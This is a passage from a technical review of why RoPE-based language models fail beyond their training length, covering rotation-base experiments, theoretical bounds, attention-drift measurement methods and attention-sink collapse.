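| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 19.35 | 37.94 | over 100 | over 100 |
| ALiBi | | 19.69 | 18.53 | 18.43 | 18.39 |

A small base raises perplexity by about 0.2 within the training length and lowers it a great deal beyond that length. This fits the idea of unseen angles, since a smaller base leaves fewer pairs that don't complete a full turn in training. But the number of such pairs doesn't fully explain the results. The model with a base of 1,000,000 has 43 of them and the model with a base of 10,000 has 33, yet the first does slightly better at 1,512 tokens. The first model's band lies around pair 15, which turns about three times in training and so has no new angles to reach. The model's perplexity still doubles, so the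 failure involves pairs outside the band.

The trade-off is weaker in a larger model, with 1.2 billion parameters and a training length of 1,024 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, perplexity was 42.4 with a base of 1,024 and 46.6 with a base of 10,000, but at 4,096 tokens the smaller base did worse. The large gain came from training with a base of 1,024 and then raising it to 8,192 when running the model. This gave a perplexity of 19.6 at 4,096 tokens and 22.9 at 8,192, but raised perplexity by 1.2 within the training length. Raising the base eightfold is almost exactly NTK-aware scaling. Oka and colleagues did not try the same step on the model with a base of 10,000, so it is unclear how much the small training base contributed.

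An older result seems to point the other way. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 2 on 4K inputs with larger bases and found that perplexity held steady up to a clear length limit, then worsened quickly. The limit rose with the base, passing 100,000 tokens for bases above 600,000. But these experiments raised the base after pre-training, which slows the rotation of pairs the model already relies on. The paper's formula for the limit depends on which pairs complete a turn in training, and *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a survey, cautions against reading it as a hard ceiling for other models.

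### Two attempts at a bound

The 2023 Position Interpolation paper by Chen and colleagues offered a proof that interpolating is safer than extrapolating. It treats the logit as a function $a(s)$ of distance $s$. Each pair of dimensions has a coefficient $h_j$ and can add at most $|h_j|$ to the logit at any distance. Training shapes $a(s)$ at whole-number distances, and between two neighbouring whole numbers the logit differs from a straight line by at most $d \max|h_j| / 295$. For distances outside the trained range, the paper uses a bound from RoFormer that is never below $2d\max|h_j|$, about 600 times the first bound.

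That ratio overstates interpolation's advantage. The first bound limits how far the logit deviates from a line, while the second limits the size of the whole logit, at both trained and new distances. The second bound is also loose. Rotation never lengthens a pair, so the $d/2$ terms can't add up to more than $\tfrac{d}{2}\max|h_j|$ at any distance. That is a quarter of the figure used, and it lowers the ratio to about 147.

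Chen and colleagues illustrated the danger by fitting $a(s)$ to random points between 0 and 2,048. The fitted curve stayed roughly within ±1 in that range but passed 8,000 outside it. With 64 pairs, a value of 8,000 needs coefficients that average at least 125 in magnitude and cancel almost perfectly at every trained distance. The fit to random points produced such coefficients, but the paper gives no evidence that a trained model has them. They also note that penalizing large coefficients in the fit brings the values outside the range down to about the size of those inside.

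*Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines how much higher a matching key scores than a random one. If the numbers in the query and the random key are independent draws with equal spread, and the matching key is the query plus noise, the expected lead at distance $m$ is proportional to $\sum_j \cos(m\theta_j)$. At distance zero every cosine is 1. As distance grows, the angles $m\theta_j$ spread around the circle and the lead shrinks. With a small base it turns negative, so random keys are expected to score higher than matching ones. Requiring a lead of at least zero at every distance up to the context length gives a minimum base: 16,000 for 2K tokens, 27,000 for 4K, 84,000 for 8K and 7.8 million for 128K.

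Llama 3 meets this threshold. LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B, both with a base of 10,000, fall below it at their training lengths but still work there. Men and colleagues allow for this, since stacked layers can pass information along in steps. In their experiments, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 4,096-token inputs with a base of 100 could retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens. Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on 32K inputs with a base of 500, kept a low perplexity at 128K tokens but failed to retrieve a fact from a context of 1K. With a base of 500, every pair of dimensions completes a turn within 4,096 tokens, so longer inputs produce no new angles. Retrieval still failed, so avoiding new angles is not enough.

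Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, drop the assumption that all pairs have equal spread, which the frequency band contradicts. Using queries and keys from trained models, they count how often a change in distance alone switches which of two keys gets the higher logit. These flips come largely from fast pairs, whose individual angles all occurred in training. Over long distances the fast pairs add up to something close to random noise, and the lower bound on the flip rate rises with their share of the logit. Slow pairs keep the ranking of keys stable but barely separate neighbouring positions. Under the paper's conditions, each comparison between two keys has a context length beyond which it can't be both stable and sensitive to position.

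### Pairs that make about half a turn

The HoPE paper, by a different Chen et al., traced the effect of new angles inside a network. They trained 125-million-parameter models on 512-token inputs, then fed them inputs that repeated one random token at every position after the first, so that only distance varied. Pairs that make between half a turn and a full turn over the training length dominated the pattern in the RoPE model's logits. In Llama 3 these would be pairs 35 to 38.

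For some pairs of dimensions, the cosine falls from 1 to −1 and starts to climb again within the training length. On 1,024-token inputs, it climbed into the upper half of its range at distances that never occurred in training. The first layer's logits became abnormal, and the attention patterns of later layers became disordered. Slower pairs contributed a small, nearly constant amount.

To find out which pairs were responsible, Chen and colleagues trained models with different sets of pairs left unrotated and scored them on copying the end of an earlier sequence. The longest inputs contained 80 sequences and exceeded the training length.

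| Pairs without rotation | Average score | Score at 80 sequences |
|---|---|---|
| None (RoPE) | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Half a turn to a full turn | 38.3 | 25.6 |
| Less than half a turn | 24.5 | 0.0 |
| Both groups (HoPE) | 60.2 | 30.6 |

Removing rotation from the slowest pairs alone does almost nothing, but it helps a good deal once rotation is also removed from the faster group, perhaps because the model would otherwise use the slow pairs instead. These results come from tiny models. The paper also includes a 3-billion-parameter HoPE model trained at 8,192 tokens, but evaluates it only on general benchmarks.

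Li and colleagues' later method, CoPE, also targets the slowest pairs, but it slows them progressively instead of stopping them outright, because an abrupt cut adds spurious oscillations to the logits at long range. They continued training Llama 3 8B on 64K inputs with the slowest 20 pairs tapered. On HELMET, a benchmark of mostly realistic long-document tasks, the average score rose from 52.9 to 58.7 at 64K, and from 14.4 to 28.5 at 256K with YaRN. The abrupt cut gave 50.7 at 64K and 18.2 at 256K. Tapering 20 pairs also worked better than tapering all 29 that had not completed a full turn in the original pre-training.

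In *LeRoPE*, Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) trained models with a learned multiplier on each pair's rotation speed. In all six runs, with training lengths from 2,048 to 8,192, one pair dominated the positional part of the logit and made a full turn about every 2.2 training lengths. The slowest pairs drifted toward no rotation. The dominant pair lowers the logits of distant keys. If its contribution follows a plain cosine, the penalty is greatest at 1.1 training lengths and then shrinks. With a training length of 2,048, this pair would then contribute the same amount to the logit of a key 4,096 tokens back as to that of a key 420 tokens back. Ordinary RoPE models of the same size had no dominant pair and spread a much weaker positional signal over several pairs.

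Training length is probably a stand-in for the distance between related tokens. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) argue in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* that the useful rotation speed depends on this distance. If related tokens lie at most $W$ apart, the best single speed is $\pi/W$, half a turn over that distance, because a faster pair would give two different distances the same cosine. They kept sequences at 4,096 tokens and varied only the length of the blocks over which a hidden value persisted, from 32 to 2,048. The average speed a small model relied on fell as 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the predicted $\pi$.

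Keeping angles familiar does not ensure that a model attends to the right item. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues trained a small model on eight labelled items, with the answer always at the middle item, which was also a fixed distance from the query. On sixteen items, the unmodified model attended to the item at the old distance, while the model with Position Interpolation attended toward the new middle. Both versions used familiar angles, and which one was right depended on the task.

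### From a shifted logit to a ruined output

Unseen rotation angles remain a standard explanation for why RoPE models fail past their training length. *Jet-Long* (2026) lists them as a reason alongside dilution, and describes the resulting logits as erratic. But erratic logits at long distances don't obviously lead to a perplexity above 1,000.

Keys near the query keep the same angles they had in training and, at least in the first layer, the same logits, so the harm must come from far keys taking attention away from them.

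To estimate roughly how much attention distant keys could take, suppose that pair 43 in Llama 3 lowers their logits with a strength of 1. Between 8,192 and 16,384 tokens, its contribution rises by 1.1, from −0.35 to +0.76. If every far key gained that much and all the logits were otherwise equal, the far half of the row would take 75% of the attention instead of 50%. This would be a serious loss for the near keys, but they would still keep a quarter of the attention, and a head that reads a blurred mixture of old text shouldn't reduce a language model to the level of an untrained one.

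Some evidence supports the rise itself. Oka and colleagues summed the cosines of the pairs up to the band, for a query and key made entirely of ones. In their small models the sum was low within the training length and higher beyond it, so distant keys scored higher at distances where the model had not been trained to ignore them. The HoPE paper adds that disorder in the first layer spreads to later ones. Neither account explains why the network can't tolerate this error when it ordinarily tolerates many irrelevant tokens. Wertheimer and colleagues propose a geometric explanation, in which the new angles stop the sink token from dominating the attention row.

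## Measurement: comparing attention with a reference matrix

A perplexity above 1,000 shows that a model has failed, but not which rows of its attention went wrong. To measure the drift itself, researchers subtract one attention matrix from another, treating one of them as correct. A model past its training length has no correct matrix, because it was never trained to attend there. Published studies therefore use different references, and the choice largely determines whether the drift they report can reflect the larger number of keys, the unfamiliar distances, both or neither.

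### Extending a model back to a length it already knows

Li and colleagues, who proposed GALI, ran their comparison entirely within the training length. They used the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 8,192 tokens, and treated it as if its training length were only 2,048 or 4,096.

1. They ran the unmodified model on one text of 8,091 tokens from NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories, and recorded its attention weights as the reference.
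2. They restricted the model to positions 0 to 2,047.
3. They extended it back to 8,192 tokens with each of six methods (NTK-aware scaling, dynamic NTK scaling, YaRN, SelfExtend, ChunkLlama and GALI) and ran it on the same text.
4. They averaged the weights over all 32 layers and 32 heads, which left one matrix per method.
5. They added up the absolute differences between each matrix and the reference, and also compared the entropy of each row.

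They then repeated the test with positions 0 to 4,095.

GALI had the smallest summed difference from the reference for both starting ranges. With 2,048 positions, it came closer than NTK-aware scaling, dynamic NTK scaling and YaRN did with 4,096. Its row entropies were also the closest to the reference, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that it produces fewer outliers.

All six methods have to distort some distances. In a text of 8,091 tokens, 56% of query–key pairs are at least 2,048 tokens apart, and a model restricted to 2,048 positions has to represent them with the angles or positions of shorter distances. For a model restricted to 4,096 positions, the share is 24%.

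### Turning the sum into a share

A sum of absolute differences over a whole matrix is hard to read, because its size depends on the length of the text. Two rows that each sum to one can differ by at most 2, which happens when they put their attention on entirely different keys. If $a$ is the extended model's matrix, $r$ the reference and $n$ the number of rows, then

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{t} \left|a_{t,j} - r_{t,j}\right| \;\le\; 2n$$

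With 8,091 rows, the maximum value of $D$ is 16,182. Dividing $D$ by this maximum gives the average share of a row's attention that would have to move to turn one matrix into the other. For example, if a reference row is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the extended row is 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the absolute differences add up to 0.4. Half of that, 0.2, is the share that moved to the third key. Over the whole matrix, a $D$ of 1,618 would mean that about 10% of the attention had moved.

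For their plots, Li and colleagues averaged neighbouring cells into blocks, and the ceiling depends on whether they summed the differences before or after doing so. If they summed afterwards, blocks of 20 by 20 cells would lower the ceiling from 16,182 to about 40, and differences of opposite sign within a block would cancel.

Sink tokens narrow the range further. If the first token takes 75% of a row in both matrices, the two rows can differ by at most 0.5 out of 2, even if they put the rest of their weight on entirely different keys. A normalized drift of 0.2 would then be close to the maximum of 0.25.

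### What averaging over heads removes

Suppose one head gives 90% of its attention to nearby keys and another gives 90% to distant ones. If an extension method made them swap roles, 80% of each head's attention would move, but the changes would sum to zero across the two heads, and their average would stay at 50% near and 50% far.

The absolute difference between two averages is never larger than the average of the absolute differences, so the sums from the GALI test are lower limits on the average drift in individual heads. The gap between the limit and the true value can differ from one method to the next. The test shows the full drift when a method shifts all heads in the same direction, but shifts in opposite directions cancel in the average and make a method look faithful.

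Averaging matters particularly for GALI, which adds random noise to its logits. In the published pseudocode, the noise's standard deviation reaches about 1 for the most distant keys. Noise one standard deviation above zero multiplies the exponential of such a key's logit by about 2.7. Averaging 1,024 matrices with independent noise shrinks it by a factor of about 32, so the averaged matrix looks much smoother than the attention any single head computes. A head-by-head comparison would include the noise in full.

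Averaging across heads can also raise row entropy. When two heads each put all their attention on a different key, each has an entropy of zero, but their average has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the entropies come from the averaged rows, as the description of the test suggests, they combine how spread out each head's attention is with how much the heads disagree. Entropy is also the same regardless of which keys receive the attention. The rows 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 both have an entropy of 0.80 nats, although 60% of the attention has moved from the first key to the third. A small entropy difference is therefore weak evidence that a method has reproduced the reference.

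### The upward shift in late rows

All six methods produced higher weights than the reference in the lower-left corner of the matrix, where late queries attend to early keys. Li and colleagues also plotted eight individual rows, and the extended models' weights were above the reference there too, by a larger margin in later rows. They attribute both patterns to the smaller range of positions, which they say raises the mean attention score.

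This explanation can't hold for attention weights, since the weights in row 8,000 average exactly 1/8,000, or 0.000125, in every model. It could hold for logits, whose mean can change, and "attention score" can mean either. But the plotted numbers are almost certainly weights, because the heat maps' scale stops at 0.0005, the average weight in row 2,000, whereas logits within one row typically differ by several units.

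The more likely explanation is that the plots leave out the largest weights. Li and colleagues dropped the values above the 90th percentile and below the 1st from the row plots to make the curves easier to see. In row 8,000, that removes the 800 largest weights, which may hold most of the attention. Suppose they hold 80% in the reference and 70% in an extended model. The other 7,200 keys then share 30% instead of 20%, so their average weight rises by half, from 0.000028 to 0.000042. The whole trimmed curve moves up, although the row's mean hasn't changed.

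So the shift suggests that the bulk of the keys gained what the top tenth lost. The 80 smallest weights, which the plots also omit, can't account for much of the gain, since they never hold more than 1% of the row's total weight. The heat maps also hide the loss, because they give every weight above 0.0005 the same colour. A recent key that drops from 0.02 to 0.01 looks unchanged, while small gains among distant keys stand out.

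Under this reading, part of Li and colleagues' explanation still holds. If logits tend to fall with distance, a key 6,000 tokens back that the method treats as 1,500 tokens back gets a higher logit than it should and takes weight from other keys. The effect should grow in later rows of the matrix. With 2,048 positions available, 32% of the keys in row 3,000 are too far back for the method to use their true distance, compared with 74% in row 8,000. GALI's noise adds to the effect, because the exponential of a noisy logit is larger on average than that of the logit alone, by about 65% when the standard deviation is 1.

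Dilution can't be the cause, because both matrices have the same number of keys in every row. The result still resembles dilution, since the leading keys lose weight to many distant ones. A flatter row therefore isn't enough to show that the number of keys caused the change.

### A reference trained at the full length

Meta trained the model labelled "2K" in this test at 8,192 tokens. Restricting its positions doesn't undo that training, so its queries and keys are already suited to rows of up to 8,192 keys. For a model trained only to 2,048 tokens, a row of 8,192 keys would be four times longer than any in its training. The test therefore measures how well a method imitates a known set of positions, but not how well it handles more keys than the model was trained on.

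This puts YaRN at a disadvantage, because its logit multiplier partly makes up for longer rows, and the rows in this test don't need that correction. If one key's logit in the reference is 8 higher than those of 8,090 equal keys, its weight is 0.27. YaRN's multiplication by about 1.30 raises that weight to 0.80, which moves more than half of the row's attention. The same change might help a model that had actually been trained on short inputs.

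GALI, by contrast, has an advantage in this comparison. Its first 2,048 tokens keep their original positions and can't attend to later ones, so its first 2,048 rows should equal the reference in every layer. Those are 25% of the matrix's rows, or 51% when 4,096 tokens keep their positions. NTK-aware scaling and YaRN have no such rows because they change rotation speeds for the whole text. Leaving the early text unchanged is a real benefit, but a question at the end of a document depends directly on the late rows, and a sum over the whole matrix doesn't separate them from the early ones. The row-by-row entropies are better evidence about the late rows, and GALI stayed closest to the reference by that measure too.

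Li and colleagues also list twelve combinations of chunk size and window size that they searched for GALI, but only one setting for each other method, although they note that SelfExtend is very sensitive to its settings. The attention comparison uses a single text, so it can't show how much the sums vary between documents.

A more basic difficulty is that the reference may not be correct. Li and colleagues report that squeezing text into a narrower range of positions improved results even on tasks that already fit the training length. If so, some departures from the unrestricted model's attention are improvements, but the distance from the reference counts them as errors. They interpret the better results as a sign that the model handles short distances better than long ones within its training range, which is also why they wanted a comparison at matched ranges.

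### Another network as the reference

Zhong and colleagues instead used LLaMA-3 as the reference for LLaMA-2 at 8,192 tokens, twice LLaMA-2's training length. Unlike LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 was trained on rows this long, so both extra keys and unfamiliar distances could contribute to the result.

They collected 10,240 attention distributions from ten sequences. Each of these models has 32 layers of 32 heads, so this is one distribution per head per sequence. They then compared the mean distributions, so opposite changes in different heads can again cancel out.

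The published Jensen–Shannon values include an unknown scaling factor, so they are useful only for ranking the methods. Even the ranking is uncertain for the two methods that came closest to LLaMA-3, NTK-aware scaling (1.68) and YaRN (1.72).

At 2,048 tokens, the published table compares the extended models only with LLaMA-2. A comparison between the unmodified LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 at that length would have helped. Both were trained on sequences that long, so any divergence would be the ordinary difference between two networks and would serve as a baseline for the 8,192-token figures. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether NTK-aware scaling has almost closed the gap to LLaMA-3 or covered only a small part of it.

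The two models also use different tokenizers, so key number 500 in LLaMA-2 is generally a different piece of text from key number 500 in LLaMA-3. The comparison can show whether attention has a similar profile across positions, such as a peak at the start and another near the query, but not whether the two models attend to the same words.

Zhong and colleagues also compared plots of each model's own attention at the two lengths. Unmodified LLaMA-2 had an orderly pattern at 2K and a fluctuating one at 8K, and the extension methods restored the orderly pattern. Comparing a model with itself avoids differences between networks and tokenizers. But rows are longer at 8K, so their average weight is lower, and only the shape of the curves is comparable.

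### Moving queries away from fixed keys

To isolate the effect of distance, an experiment has to lengthen the gap between a query and its keys without adding keys or changing any vector. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models* while testing a way to save memory.

A looped language model applies the same stack of layers several times to each token and stores keys and values for every pass. Chen, Zhang and their co-authors replaced the stored keys and values of older tokens with a shorter vector, called a latent. They froze the original weights and trained added matrices so that attention over the latents would match the reference, which is the original model's attention over its full set of keys and values.

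The first phase of training used sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, so the added matrices can fit the right logits at those distances in ways that fail further out. At the start of training, each pair of numbers in the latent combines only rotary pairs that share a speed, so rotating the latent is equivalent to rotating the keys, but training can then mix the speeds.

Suppose part of a key ends up in a latent pair that rotates 0.0002 radians per token too fast. At a distance of 2,048 tokens, the angle is wrong by 0.41 radians, and the cosine of the error is 0.92. At 6,000 tokens the cosine is 0.36, and at 14,000 it is −0.94, which reverses the sign of the contribution.

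Chen and colleagues took the first 2,048 tokens of 24 prompts from RULER, a benchmark of synthetic retrieval and tracking tasks. They ran the original model once, saved its internal vectors, and then increased the position numbers of the last 256 queries by up to 14K without moving the keys. This increased every query–key distance by the same amount without changing the number of keys or the content of any vector. At each shift, they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original attention and the latent version, which is zero when the two distributions match, over keys at least 128 tokens before the query.

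The experiment compared two continuations of one partly trained model, each 100 training steps long. One used ordinary positions. The other used shifted positions, with random offsets added to up to four chunks in three quarters of the sequences. A sequence of 2,048 tokens could then contain distances of up to 16K between positions.

| Training of the added matrices | No shift | Queries 4K later | Queries 14K later |
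|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 0.022 | 0.098 | about 0.09 |
| Shifted positions | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.032 |

Distance alone more than quadrupled the divergence, and shifting the positions removed most of the increase without lengthening the input. The test also avoids the averaging problem of the GALI comparison, because Chen and colleagues computed the divergence for each layer and loop before averaging. Both versions of attention start from the same vectors, so errors from earlier layers don't accumulate in the result.

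The same change in training raised accuracy on full RULER prompts, where the long distances are real.

| Context length | Ordinary positions | Shifted positions | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 81.5 | 82.3 | 85.2 |
| 8K | 71.2 | 73.7 | 80.7 |
| 16K | 54.3 | 62.7 | 74.7 |

At 16K, shifted positions recovered 8.4 of the 20.4 points between the latent version and the original, or about 41%. In the query test, they removed about 95% of the extra divergence at a shift of 4K and about 85% at 14K. So more than half of the accuracy loss at 16K remained even though shifted positions had removed most of the drift caused by distance alone.

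Part of the remainder probably comes from other parts of the design. This early version kept exact keys for only the last 32 tokens, and it sometimes repeated the instruction at the end of the prompt instead of answering. A later version, which kept exact keys for 128 tokens and had 200 more training steps that included real 16K documents, reached 69.1. A test with 2,048 keys also can't show what happens when distance and key count grow together, as they do in a real prompt, or when small errors pass through many layers.

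The moved queries are also unnatural because, after a shift of 4K, a query has no keys in the 4,000 positions just before it, which never happens in ordinary text. The reference has the same gap, so the comparison is fair, but neither version's attention at that shift is what the model would produce on a real 6,000-token text.

### Splitting the divergence by distance

Chen and colleagues also worked out how to assign drift to particular distances. The usual formula for the Kullback–Leibler divergence has negative terms for keys that gained weight, so its partial sums are hard to interpret. They rewrote it as

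$$\mathrm{KL}(r_t \,\|\, a_t) = \sum_{j=1}^{t}\left[ r_{t,j} \ln\frac{r_{t,j}}{a_{t,j}} - r_{t,j} + a_{t,j} \right]$$

The two added terms cancel over a whole row because both rows sum to one, and they make every bracket zero or positive. For a key whose weight rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the usual term is −0.069 and the bracket is 0.031. Adding up the brackets for keys at distances 1 to 31, 32 to 127 and so on then shows which range contributes most.

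Chen and colleagues applied this comparison to a latent model that kept no recent tokens exact, using 16 mathematical documents of 2,048 tokens. Keys 1 to 127 tokens back received 26.6% of the original attention and accounted for 48.7% of the divergence. Keys at least 1,024 tokens back received 29.5% of the attention but accounted for only 11.0% of the divergence. At these lengths, the latent version was least accurate near the query, so they decided to keep recent keys exact.

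These figures measure errors from compression within 2,048 tokens, so they don't predict where an overlong input causes drift. But applying the same method to each head in the GALI test would show directly whether the nearest keys lost the weight that the distant keys gained, which the trimmed plots can't show.

### Shifting every position index

The last kind of reference is the attention matrix for the same text with different position numbers. If every position number shifts by the same amount, the distances between tokens and the number of keys per query stay the same, so any drift has to come from the absolute position. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* for models with RoPE and for models with absolute position encoding, an older scheme that adds a learned or fixed vector $p_t$ to the token at position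 $t$.

With absolute encoding, the logit between tokens $x_a$ and $x_b$ is proportional to

$$\big(W_Q(x_a + p_a)\big) \cdot \big(W_K(x_b + p_b)\big)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. Multiplying this out gives four terms, and three of them contain a position vector. Moving both tokens by $k$ replaces $p_a$ and $p_b$ with $p_{a+k}$ and $p_{b+k}$, and Zhang and colleagues proved that the logit then changes for almost every possible setting of the parameters. With RoPE, where only the distance counts, the logit stays as it was.

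The test covered four trained models of each kind, with shifts of 16, 64 and 256 positions. In the models with absolute encoding, the largest change to a first-layer logit was between 0.42 and 1.19 times the largest logit. In the RoPE models, the largest change in any layer was $4.4 \times 10^{-12}$, which is rounding error at 64-bit precision.

The answers followed the same pattern. Among 33 public models at 32-bit precision, those with absolute encoding lost between 0.13 and 0.52 in accuracy when all position indices shifted by 256. The RoPE and ALiBi models changed 40 of 948,000 answers. In practice, these shifts occur when a server pads a prompt on the left or reuses stored text at a different position.

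In a RoPE model, attention does not drift merely because a token's position number exceeds the training length. LLaMA 7B should give a 500-token passage the same attention whether its tokens are numbered 0 to 499 or 100,000 to 100,499, apart from rounding. The drift has to come from the distances between tokens or the number of keys.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues kept the first part of the prompt at its usual indices and started the rest 64 positions later. The answers changed under every encoding, including RoPE and ALiBi. This is a milder form of the moved-query test, with a gap far smaller than the distances in these models' training data. Familiar distances also affect attention, so a change in attention after a partial shift doesn't by itself show that the model is processing an unfamiliar distance.

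For a RoPE model, the full index shift should produce zero drift. It is the only one of these comparisons with a known correct result, so researchers can also use it to check their measuring code. Any drift above rounding error points to a mistake in how they assign positions or collect weights.

The table lists these references, along with Hu and colleagues' comparison of the final tokens of a passage at the training length and beyond it.

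| Reference | What differs in the tested matrix | Drift it can detect | Drift it can't detect or separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model and text, original positions (GALI test) | Distances squeezed into a smaller range | Poor imitation of trained positions | Dilution, and changes that cancel between heads |
| Another model with a longer training length (LLaMA-3) | The network, its tokenizer and its training length | Departure from a profile learned on long text | Length effects from ordinary differences between networks |
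| Same model on a shorter input that ends with the same text | More keys and longer distances | The total change with length | Dilution from unfamiliar distances, and both from the normal fall in average weight |
| Exact attention with the same moved queries (latent attention test) | Attention over latents in place of exact keys | Errors that grow with distance alone | Dilution, and errors that build up across layers |
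| Same text, every index shifted | Absolute position only | Dependence on absolute position, and measurement bugs | Any effect of longer distances or more keys |

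## Observation of trained models: the first token loses its share of attention

Past the training length, the first token, which is the usual attention sink, loses so much of its share of attention that the choice of reference hardly matters. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, measured this share in three models on inputs twice as long as their training lengths. In Llama 3 8B, the first token received on average 46.7% of the attention from queries within the training length of 8,192 tokens, 10% from the next 4,096 queries, and 0.5% from the 4,096 after those. The model's perplexity rose from 6.74 at the training length to above 1,000 at twice that length.

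Some of this fall is dilution from the longer rows. If the sink kept a fixed lead over otherwise equal keys, a lead of about 7.9 would reproduce the 46.7%, and the longer rows alone would lower the share to 22% and then 16%. The table gives the same estimate for the other two models, Yi-9B from the Chinese company 01.AI and a small NoPE model that Dong and colleagues trained from scratch.

| Model | Share within training length | 1 to 1.5 times that length | Longer rows alone | 1.5 to 2 times | Longer rows alone |
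|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (RoPE) | 46.7% | 10% | 22% | 0.5% | 16% |
| Yi-9B (RoPE) | 68% | 34% | 43% | 5.6% | 35% |
| Small model (NoPE) | 17% | 2% | 4.5% | 0.06% | 3.3% |

The estimate is rough because heads differ in how strongly they favour the sink. But the sink's share of attention in Llama 3 fell more than ninetyfold, which no mix of fixed logit leads could produce. Either the sink's logit dropped or the logits of other keys rose.

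### Keys and queries in opposed clusters

Wertheimer and colleagues concluded that the other keys rose. They ran Wikipedia text through the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B and checked the results on Google's Gemma 7B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 7B.

Wertheimer and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between vectors in trained models (their "cosine distance", although 1 means the same direction). Before rotation, the cosine between two keys in the same head is generally close to 1, as is the cosine between two queries, while the average cosine between a key and a query is negative. Each head's keys therefore form one tight bundle and its queries another, and the two bundles point partly away from each other. This differs from the common picture of attention as a lookup, in which a query points the same way as the key it matches and is roughly perpendicular to all the rest. That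 picture would be a natural default, because random directions in a space of 128 dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

This arrangement works because a background logit of −8 with a match at 0 gives the same attention weights as a background of 0 with a match at 8. It also makes a sink easy to build, since the first token's short key gives a near-zero logit, which is higher than a negative background. The first token is an easier default than the current token because a key near the origin doesn't need to align with the query. A token's own key and query come from the same vector, but they are hard to align when keys and queries lie in separate bundles.

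Rotation can't lengthen a vector, so the sink's logit stays near zero however far away the query is. The sink can lose its share of attention only if other logits rise toward it.

### How rotation pulls the clusters apart

Rotation makes keys that pointed the same way point in different directions, and they spread out more as the text gets longer. Within the training length, the models' learned vectors are such that rotation makes the average cosine between keys and queries more negative, which favours the sink. The cosine starts to rise only after the training length, which is 2,048 tokens for OLMo and 8,192 for Llama 3 and Gemma. RoPE's formula doesn't depend on those lengths, so the turning point must come from training.

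Average cosines compare only two vectors at a time, so to describe a whole cluster, Wertheimer and colleagues stacked a head's $n$ keys as the rows of a matrix $X$ and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$. The largest part of the keys' total squared length that lies along any single direction is $\sigma_1^2$. In Llama 3, before rotation, that direction holds over 75% of the total on average, and between about half and nearly all of it in individual heads. The stable rank, which is the total squared length divided by $\sigma_1^2$, estimates how many directions the cluster fills. It is 1 when every key lies along one direction, 1.33 when the first direction holds 75%, and 128 when keys with 128 numbers spread evenly in all directions.

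Their lemma says how far rotation can shrink $\sigma_1$. Assume that every key is a multiple of one unit vector $v$, and let $\alpha_k$ be the length of $v$'s two numbers in rotary pair $k$, so that the squares $\alpha_k^2$ add up to 1. After rotation, the points in pair $k$ lie around a circle. Over many turns they cover it evenly, and each of the circle's two axes gets half of the pair's squared length. Pairs that turn at different speeds become uncorrelated, so no direction can combine them. The best single direction then lies inside one pair, and as the input grows

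$$\frac{\sigma_1(\text{rotated})}{\sigma_1(\text{original})} \;\to\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\max_k \alpha_k$$

The ratio is 0.71 if $v$ lies entirely in one pair and 0.088 if it is spread evenly over 64 pairs. Rotation spreads the keys, which were clustered away from the origin, around it. Their total squared length doesn't change, so the stable rank rises by a factor of $2/\max_k \alpha_k^2$, which is between 2 and 128 for these keys.

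The lemma describes a limit, and Llama 3's slowest pairs have barely turned at 16,384 tokens, so much of the bundle should still be intact there. The lemma also does not include the training length, so the connection between them comes from measurements. In Llama 3, the first singular value fell smoothly up to about 4,096 tokens and faster above 8,192, while the stable rank of the keys rose throughout. The proof also requires that the keys' lengths vary little from one token to the next. Real text probably breaks that condition, although random fluctuations should average out.

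Once the clusters overlap, some keys point the same way as a query by chance, and their logits turn positive. A small fraction of such keys can take most of the sink's attention. A sink with a logit of 0 gets 15% of the attention in a row of 16,384 keys with a background logit of −8. If 1% of the other keys rose to a logit of 1, the sink's share would drop to 0.2%.

### The same vectors before rotation

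Wertheimer and colleagues then plotted the sink's weight in Llama 3 against input length. With rotation, the weight varied a good deal within the training length but did not decline. Beyond 8,192 tokens, it fell sharply towards zero. The highest query–key product in each row rose steadily with length. Without rotation, both the weight and the highest product stayed roughly constant.

The "without rotation" attention comes from a normal run of the same model. The researchers took the keys and queries from that run just before the rotation step and calculated the attention those vectors would have given. Switching RoPE off during the run would have broken the network and passed errors from layer to layer.

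Both versions of a row have the same number of keys, so dilution can't explain why only the rotated one loses its sink, and the rising maximum isn't just the result of picking the largest of more numbers. The comparison also shows that the layers keep producing tightly clustered keys and queries far beyond the training length, even though the layers before them already receive disturbed input. It establishes that rotation removes the sink in a RoPE model, but because the model never uses the unrotated attention, it doesn't show whether the missing sink is what ruins the output.

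### RoPE-ID, a design built on the explanation

If the explanation is right, a model should extrapolate when its clusters stay partly separate at any length and reach their final degree of overlap during training, so that longer inputs don't increase the overlap. Wertheimer and colleagues built RoPE-ID to meet both conditions. It rotates only half of the numbers in each query and key, which leaves the other half permanently clustered. The slowest rotated pair makes two full turns within the training length, and the fastest makes one turn every 32 tokens.

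They trained models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 4,096-token inputs, along with two designs that each meet only one condition. "Fast rotation" rotates every pair quickly enough to complete a turn in training, so the clusters merge entirely. "Half rotation" applies ordinary RoPE, including its slow pairs, to half the numbers. The table gives the average score over RULER's 13 tasks.

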